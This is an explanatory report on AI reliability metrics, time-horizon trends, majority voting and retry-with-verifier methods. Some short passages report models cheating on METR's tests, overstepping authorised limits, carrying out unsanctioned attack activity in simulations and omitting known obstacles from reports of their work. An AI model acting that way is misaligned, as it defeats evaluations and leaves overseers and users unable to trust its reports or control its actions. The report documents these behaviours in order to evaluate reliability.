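# Whether better models, cheaper computation or new architectures remove reliability failures from deployed AI

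## What counts as a reliability failure and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence systems built on large language models now answer customers, write software and do office work. Many run as agents, which complete a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as searching a database or changing a booking. These systems can often do a task, but not every time. Reliability means how dependably a system gives acceptable results across repeated runs, varied inputs and real conditions. Accuracy, a simpler measure, is the average share of tasks the system does correctly.

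Three developments might make AI systems more reliable. Developers can scale models by using more parameters, data and training computation. As computation gets cheaper, operators can also use more of it when running a model, on longer reasoning or repeated attempts, which researchers call test-time computation. Some researchers are also working on different architectures. People disagree about whether any of this will end failures in deployed systems, partly because they mean different things by "failure" and "end".

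For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Huang and colleagues had a version of Claude, the company's model, interview 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of them. Each person could raise several concerns, and for many unreliability was not the main one. The sample also consists of people who already found the product worth using. Of those who described unreliable AI as an obstacle to good decisions, 79% had seen it happen.

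### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems each score 90% on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. System A always solves the same 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. System B has a 90% chance of solving any task on any attempt. A single run of the benchmark would not reveal this difference, but an operator would soon notice it. Once the operator has found the tasks that A cannot do, people can take those over, whereas B may fail tomorrow at a task it did correctly today.

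Repeated runs show the difference between A and B. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, added pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. B's pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%, while A's stays at 90%. B's pass@8 is very close to 100%, but A's is still 90% because more attempts only repeat the same mistakes. Errors are correlated when repeated runs, or different models, make them on the same tasks, and A's are perfectly correlated.

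| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

A high pass@k is useful only if a verifier can pick out the attempt that worked. A verifier is a program, model or person that checks whether an output is correct. Programmers can often use automated tests for this. But a customer who has just received the wrong refund isn't helped if the agent would have got it right in seven other conversations.

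The last row of the table measures consistency, which is whether a system gives the same outcome on repeated runs of the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then averages over tasks. For A, p is either 1 or 0 on each task, so it scores 1. For B, p is 0.9, so the score is 0.8², or 0.64. A task that succeeds half the time scores zero. An agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two scores 0.04. A system that always fails scores 1, so the score means little without the accuracy beside it. Small samples also inflate the score. With five runs per task, B would score 0.71 on average.

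To estimate pass^k, Yao and colleagues run each task n times, count the c successes, and compute the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This fraction is C(c,k) / C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. A shortcut is to raise the overall success rate to the power k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). The shortcut assumes the same chance of success on every task, as with system B, and gives too low a figure when some tasks are easy and others hard.

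Real agents mostly fall between A and B. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. With the same single-attempt rate, A's pass^8 would be 61% and B's about 2%. Recent models still show such gaps on some work. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts (pass@3) on 54% of one group of 48 tasks, and all three times (pass^3) on 31%. On a different group of 18 tasks, it failed every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had identical pass@3 and pass^3 on one group, as A would.

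Many published scores cannot show whether a system succeeds consistently when it repeats a task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, and WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, report results from a single attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by the average success rate and reliability by the share of tasks solved on every run.

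### Robustness, confidence and severity

Reliability also includes robustness, which repeated runs of an identical task do not test. An agent is robust if its performance holds when wording, data formats or tools change in ways that should not matter. For example, a customer may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan" and mean the same thing. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones, and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 72% when testers reword its instructions scores 0.8. They use the same ratio when a tool times out or returns an error.

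Two further properties concern confidence. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that reviews changes to a program and blocks any that it is more than 85% sure contain a bug. If only 55% of the changes it flags with 90% confidence actually contain bugs, it will block many sound changes. Discrimination is whether stated confidence is higher on tasks the system gets right than on those it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

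A system can have one property without the other. If A and B both attach 90% confidence to every answer, both are perfectly calibrated, but their scores don't show which answers to check. A's failures sit in fixed places, so a better confidence score could mark them. For B, no forecast made before an attempt can improve on 90%, and only inspecting the finished output could help. Discrimination is necessary for abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or handing the case to a person, when unsure. An agent that cannot rank its own cases by how likely they are to fail will hand over the wrong ones.

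Severity is how much harm a failure does. Two file-management agents may both complete 80% of their tasks, but if one sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder and the other sometimes deletes it permanently, the second agent's failures are more severe. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe among many harmless runs.

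### Deciding what a failure is

Engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition is hard to apply to agents. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will meet, and the surrounding software keeps changing. People may also disagree about whether a failure has occurred, for example when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route.

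Automated grading can produce both false passes and false failures. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the one correct state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass while processing a return that the customer never confirmed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task on τ-bench's successor because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result. The same model's score on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed grading faults and made the software around the model less restrictive. A low score is therefore weak evidence of unreliability until somebody has read the failed runs.

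### How small errors add up

High reliability is harder for agents to achieve than it sounds because they work in many steps. If any wrong step spoils the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete the 100-step task 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

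The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes do better than the formula predicts, but an early mistake that misleads every later step can do more damage than a single failed step. A success rate means little without the length of the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, combines the two in a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The usual rate is 50%, which few employers would accept for unattended work.

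### The four layers of a deployed system

A deployed system has several layers, each of which can fail in its own way: the model, its integration with tools and data, the monitoring that shows the operator how the system is doing, and the people who review its work.

In a familiar failure of the model layer, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay damages. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. An integration failure can occur when a flight database changes its date format from "2025-01-15" to "Jan 15, 2025" and the agent then reads the wrong date. In monitoring, an operator might count the messages that report a completed booking but never check whether the reservations exist. In human review, a tired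 clerk might approve a refund for the wrong amount because the agent's explanation reads well.

One fault can affect several layers of a system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a change to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every later turn, so the model worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and internal evaluations did not at first reproduce what users were reporting. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A better model might have helped even though the fault was in the integration. When the company repeated the automated review with the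 full code available, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

Ordinary variation makes such faults harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes earlier infrastructure bugs that had degraded Claude's answers. In that case too, the company could not easily tell the first complaints from normal user feedback. NIST, the American standards agency, cites AI systems' unpredictable variability as a reason to monitor them after release. If a better model only moves failures, or the work of checking for them, to integration, monitoring or human review, it has not removed the reliability problem.

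### Reviewed work, unattended work and four meanings of "eliminate"

Suppose a coding assistant proposes 1,000 changes a month, of which 100 are wrong, and a programmer reads each one before it takes effect. If the programmer catches 80 of the bad changes, those cause only some delay and irritation. The other 20 become undetected errors, meaning errors that pass every check and take effect. An unattended agent with the same accuracy and no other checks puts all 100 into effect. Review by programmers is why coding assistants could spread widely while they still made frequent mistakes. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, calls 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable for automation. That holds wherever a failure is seriously harmful or hard to undo, but it is probably too sweeping as a general rule, since an agent that sorts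 newsletters could fail one time in ten without much harm.

Review also takes time, and delegation saves none when checking a piece of work takes as long as doing it. One American in Anthropic's interviews complained of a permanent "fact-check tax".

The same example shows why "eliminating" failures needs a definition. Suppose a new model makes mistakes on 5% of changes instead of 10%. It fails less often per task, but more failures may go undetected. If the remaining 50 mistakes are subtler and the programmer catches only half, 25 take effect, which is more than before. The total number of failures also depends on how much the firm uses the model. If the firm trusts the new model with 4,000 changes a month, 200 will be wrong, up from 100 with the old model.

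In the strictest sense, removing reliability failures means having none at all, which testing alone cannot establish. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 independent runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Aviation certification rules also allow some risk. They aim to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

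## The case that better models will remove most failures

The strongest case for better models allows for some remaining failures and rests on two observations. Small gains in accuracy per step let a system finish much longer tasks, and the length of task that leading models can finish has been doubling every few months. If the doubling continues, the tasks people give AI systems today will be far shorter than the longest ones those systems can finish, and the systems will almost never fail at them.

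Developers make this case when marketing each new release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's new frontier model, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are the company's own figures for average scores, and an average can rise without results becoming more consistent across repeated runs. Researchers who study how errors build up over long tasks have a better argument.

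### Why small gains per step matter

The earlier calculation of how small errors add up also works in reverse. A system with accuracy p per step completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to the success rate s that a user requires, and taking logarithms, gives the longest task the system can do at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
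|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

A system that is right 99.9% of the time scores barely higher on a single-step test than one that is right 99% of the time, but it can handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue from this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is, because "marginal gains in single-step accuracy can compound into exponential improvements" in task length. However, the more accurate system completes 693 steps only half the time, and a user who wants 99% success can trust it with just 10.

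The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with an exercise that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones from the same family. Because the dictionary gave every model the knowledge it needed, this is direct evidence that scale improves reliability and not just knowledge, though the researchers tested at most four sizes per family and did not try to fit a scaling law.

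Accuracy also fell as the exercise went on. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a controlled share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone did not explain the decline. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors presented as their own, and scaling didn't fix this. Training teaches models to continue text plausibly, which likely leads them to add more mistakes to a history already full of them.

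Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results, may make it less likely to simply continue the text. The experiment also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked on each turn more or less afresh.

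In a second test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, those results would imply about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, a difference that few short tests would reveal. Both models date from 2025, and adding numbers from a list is much simpler than booking travel, where an agent has many possible actions and may carry out a bad plan without error. Sinha and colleagues call progress on their exercise necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Their scoring is also harsh in giving no credit to a model that notices and repairs a mistake.

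### How METR measures task length

Steps are easy to count in an artificial exercise but not in office work, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those rates. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

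The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's 50% horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's post on that revision, converted the trend to about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The forecaster expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation and could no longer expand so fast.

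The slowdown had apparently not come by November 2026, when METR published its latest results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish still doubles about every 3.6 months.

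The case depends on whether horizons also grow at higher success rates, and so far they have. METR's first study found doubling times of 212 days at 50% success and 213 days at 80%. METR expects a similar trend at still higher rates but has not measured them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in February 2026 that horizons at 80% success on its own cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports this estimate and adds that two later models beat the trend.

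### From 50% success to 99%

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter the 99% horizon is than the 50% horizon in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same risk of failure, or hazard rate, in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. Its chance of success then declines exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

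On Ord's assumption, the horizon at any success rate s is ln(s)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The multiplier is 0.32 for 80% success, 0.15 for 90% and 1/69 for 99%. Each further nine, as in 99.9%, shrinks the horizon by another factor of ten. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. By this formula, a model with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours would reach 80% success on tasks of about 5 hours and 99% on tasks of 14 minutes.

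Measured 80% horizons have tended to be shorter than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. At GPT-5's ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little under three hours.

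Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a hazard rate that can change during the task. He modelled the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the overall scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. He found κ below 1 for every AI model he tested, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result and withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he put the typical κ for AI agents at about 0.6.

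If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one whose hazard falls during a task does better on very long tasks but worse on short ones, because more of its failures happen early. This matters for 99% reliability, which agents can reach only on short tasks. The table gives figures for both cases with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. "Delay" is the time between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the higher-reliability horizon reaching that same length, if horizons double every four months.

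| Success rate | Horizon, constant hazard | Delay | Horizon, falling hazard (κ = 0.6) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 7 months | 2 h 25 min | 11 months |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 11 months | 42 min | 18 months |
| 99% | 14 min | 2 years | 50 seconds | 3 years 5 months |

The 50-second figure is rough because it depends on which curve is used, and the data barely distinguish Hamilton's from METR's. Each curve fitted better for seven of the 14 language models Hamilton compared, and METR's fitted very slightly better overall. But the 99% horizon on Hamilton's curve is about a twentieth as long as on METR's, according to Ord, who concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". Larger models had lower hazards throughout a task, but Hamilton found no link between model size and κ, which describes how the hazard changes as the task goes on. He warns against making much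 of this, because the estimates are noisy and METR's longer tasks are also its harder ones.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If an agent will always fail some tasks of every length, its failures will look concentrated at the start even if it never gets better at correcting itself. The fitted shape would then be weak evidence of how an agent behaves during any one task.

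### The same task or a longer one

Better models raise reliability under either curve, but the choice of curve changes how long it takes to reach 99%. Ord points out that if a new model cuts the hazard by the same factor throughout a task, horizons at every success rate lengthen by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. If today's agent succeeds on half its attempts at a one-hour task and the hazard is constant, success rises to 71% after the horizon doubles once, 84% after two doublings and 99% after about six. Six doublings at four months each take two years. In 2025, when the doubling time was seven months, Ord estimated about four years for the same improvement. With the falling hazard, success after six doublings is about 94%, and reaching 99% takes roughly four more doublings.

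By this reasoning, if the trend holds and the work resembles METR's tasks, a firm that uses an agent to process the same kind of invoice year after year can expect most of the agent's failures to disappear. The optimistic case is strong, especially for repetitive work like this.

Better agents can fail just as often per task if users give them longer tasks. Suppose a consultant delegates tasks of the length that an agent finishes 80% of the time. If the agent has a 50% horizon of three hours and a constant hazard, those tasks take about one hour. Two years later the horizon is 192 hours, and she delegates tasks of about 62 hours, so the agent still fails one time in five. The agent has improved greatly, since 62 hours of work split into one-hour tasks would once have produced about 12 failures and now produces an average of 0.2. But each failure can now spoil 62 hours of work instead of one,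 so the share of delegated work that goes wrong has not changed.

Both patterns can occur in the same firm, and they explain some of the disagreement about whether models are becoming reliable. One person thinks of a task from last year that now works every time, while another thinks of one the agent got wrong this morning. Better models remove most failures from a fixed list of tasks, but whether they remove most failures from deployed AI depends on how quickly users add new tasks. Some users may add them slowly. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!, May 2026) argued that a new record for autonomy would not by itself persuade American companies to delegate more.

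### How far to trust the horizons

METR is more cautious about its chart than many people who cite it. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used until autumn 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimates also change when the tasks change, and the January revision raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

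The difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It estimated the model's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs with cheating, and it considers neither figure reliable.

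METR doesn't publish the 99% horizon, which matters most for unattended work. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing his curve from METR's at failure rates around 0.01% would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The two-year delay is therefore an extrapolation from success rates of 50% and 80%, and no experiment has yet confirmed it.

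METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The November update added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. The exponential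 trend is therefore good evidence about work that a program can check, but much weaker evidence about other work.

### A test that models went from always failing to always passing

AISI published a result that supports the optimists in December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, or cyber range, as its hardest test of whether a model could carry out a cyberattack unaided. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five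 hours*.

With a constant hazard, going from 5% to 95% success on a fixed task takes about six doublings of the time horizon, or two years. Some changes may be much faster. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. The smooth curves show averages over many tasks, but a single task can go from near-certain failure to near-certain success between one release and the next. The constant-hazard estimate may therefore be too pessimistic for anyone waiting to automate one particular task.

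Twelve successes are a small sample. A system with a true success rate of 78% would pass 12 independent runs in a row about 5% of the time. A setup error also gave both Astra models more initial access to the network than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* lists other limits: the network had no real users and no security team to respond, and the models ran without the safeguards of the public versions. The result shows higher consistency on one difficult simulated task than most sceptics would have predicted, but it doesn't give a success rate against a defended company.

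### Setbacks between releases

A long upward trend can include releases that are worse in some respect than earlier ones. For example, in one test of whether its models stay within the limits that the user or operator has set, OpenAI gave them difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped the limits 48% of the time when it ran without additional safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026). A better model seemed to have removed this failure.

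Later that month Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra had a clean record in OpenAI's own test, but on 28 September AISI reported that in its simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

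GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI describes the model's results as similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests of this kind. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement in the card that the new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A user who relies on those reports may accept unfinished work as complete.

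Defenders of the optimistic case can reply that OpenAI caught the GPT-6.1 fault before the public release and shipped a successor within about two months. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats one bad model as proof that progress has stopped, but it helps operators less, because they have to run a particular release. A time horizon measures whether an agent can finish a task, and an agent can get better at finishing tasks without getting better at respecting limits. An operator who upgrades needs to test for both, even on a task the old model handled well.

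## The case that cheaper computation can buy reliability

An operator who can't wait for a better model can use more computation with the current one. The operator can run each task several times and keep the most common answer, test each result and retry the failures, or let the model reason for longer. These methods should get cheaper as computation does, so their supporters expect high reliability to become affordable even with imperfect models.

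Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Computer memory sometimes flips a stored bit, and networks corrupt messages in transit. Users rarely notice because the hardware stores or sends extra information that it uses to find and repair the damage. The simplest scheme keeps three copies of every bit and uses the majority value. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin apply the same idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). However, redundancy works only when the copies fail separately. For example, a second pump doesn't help in a power cut if both pumps run off the same supply.

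### What a vote can remove

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. An operator runs each task five times and takes the most common answer, which is wrong only if at least three runs are wrong. The chance of exactly three wrong runs is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, because there are ten ways to choose which three fail. Four or five wrong runs add another 0.05%. The vote is wrong 0.86% of the time, about a twelfth as often as a single run, for five times the computation. This assumes that all the wrong runs give the same answer. If they give many different answers, the vote is wrong even less often.

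Now suppose 8 of the 10 percentage points of error come from tasks the model always gets wrong. On the other 92% of tasks it errs about 2.2% of the time, and a majority vote over five runs nearly eliminates those errors. The overall error rate still can't fall below 8%, however many runs the operator pays for.

| Runs per task | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, 8 of 10 points persistent |
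|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 8.0% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 8.0% |

Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right only 40% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 32% of the time.

Real models make both kinds of error, as GPT-5 did on METR's longer tasks. Extra runs could help with the tasks on which its results were mixed, but not with the third that it failed every time, even with a perfect method of choosing between runs. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because METR ran each task only six times, and a model that solves a task one time in 20 would probably fail six times in a row. The operator would then need many more runs and a way to recognise the rare success, because a vote would discard it.

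A vote also needs answers that a program can compare. A program can check whether five runs of a tax calculation gave the same number, but five drafts of a contract will all differ. If an agent changes bookings or sends payments, running it five times could make five payments. The operator has to hold the vote before the agent acts, or run the attempts in a copy of the live system.

### A million steps without an error

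The most striking success for this approach is MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues built to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more.

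MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. It worked in three stages.

1. It split the task into single moves. Each call to the model contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. No call contained the history of the game, so the model had no long record of earlier work to confuse it.
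2. It discarded suspect responses. MAKER threw away any response longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and any response in the wrong format.
3. It held a vote on every move. The system collected responses until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next call.

The vote is a version of the gambler's ruin, an old problem in probability. If each response is right with probability p, and all the wrong responses agree, an answer that must lead by k votes is correct with probability

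1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing without an error. Without voting, a model that is right on 99.9% of steps has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. With a lead of two votes, it would finish the 20-disk puzzle about 35% of the time, and with a lead of three, 99.9% of the time. The next table shows the lead needed for at least a 90% chance of success.

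| Accuracy of one response | Lead needed | Average responses per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |

No lead is large enough if the model is wrong more often than right.

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s. At 99% accuracy, a puzzle of about 1,000 moves needs a lead of two, and one of a million moves needs a lead of four. A task a thousand times as long therefore costs about two thousand times as much. This result depends on splitting the task finely. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two responses would rarely match from beginning to end, and by the same calculation the cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

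MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most moves needed only three votes, although one took 18 rounds. Errors were not fully independent. When Meyerson and colleagues examined the first two votes on each move, they found that both were wrong far more often than would be expected by chance, unless they discarded long and badly formatted responses. A rambling answer was a sign that the model had become confused. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for short responses and about one in ten for those over 700 tokens.

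### What made the puzzle suitable

The result is real, but Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. A few numbers describe the whole position, and each move has one correct answer, so a program can count votes by checking for an exact match. The moves are about equally difficult, and the model's accuracy did not fall as the number of disks grew. Most importantly, every prompt included the winning strategy, so the model only had to carry out a plan, not make one. The researchers also knew the right answer to every move in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose how large a lead in votes to require before paying for the full run.

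Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution rather than insight. In early experiments, they had agents vote on how to divide a problem as well as how to solve its parts, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. Much office work is harder to divide. A clerk settling an insurance claim may not know which documents matter until she has read them, and a mistaken plan can make every later step wrong even if the agent performs each one perfectly. Where a firm already has a written procedure with small, checkable steps, such as copying fields from forms into a database, MAKER is good evidence that cheap models can follow it very reliably. A conventional program could also do some of that work, just as it can solve the puzzle.

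The researchers estimated that gpt-oss-20B would be the cheapest model to use. They chose gpt-4.1-mini instead because the service that supplied it was more dependable, which mattered in a run of millions of calls.

### Retries and imperfect checks

Retrying with a verifier can achieve more than voting because it needs only one success. With a perfect verifier, a model that succeeds half the time will produce an acceptable answer within ten attempts 99.9% of the time. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs is close to perfect, but most verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers.

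Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. The operator keeps trying until it accepts something. If the model is right with probability p and the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability f, the accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The formula gives 91% for a model that is right half the time and 71% for one that is right 20% of the time. It does not include the number of attempts, so allowing more attempts cannot raise either figure. A model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt would beat the 20% model even if that model could retry forever.

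Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They had models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write short programs, usually at least 200 per task on one benchmark. They accepted any program that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether it was correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any amount of resampling.

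They also asked how many attempts an operator should allow if bad code does damage. They gave a correct program a value of 1 and a faulty one that passed the tests a penalty between 0 and 8. The best limit was often below ten attempts, even when computation was free, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, and a program accepted on a harder task is more likely to be wrong. For weak models and heavily penalized bugs, the best limit was sometimes zero.

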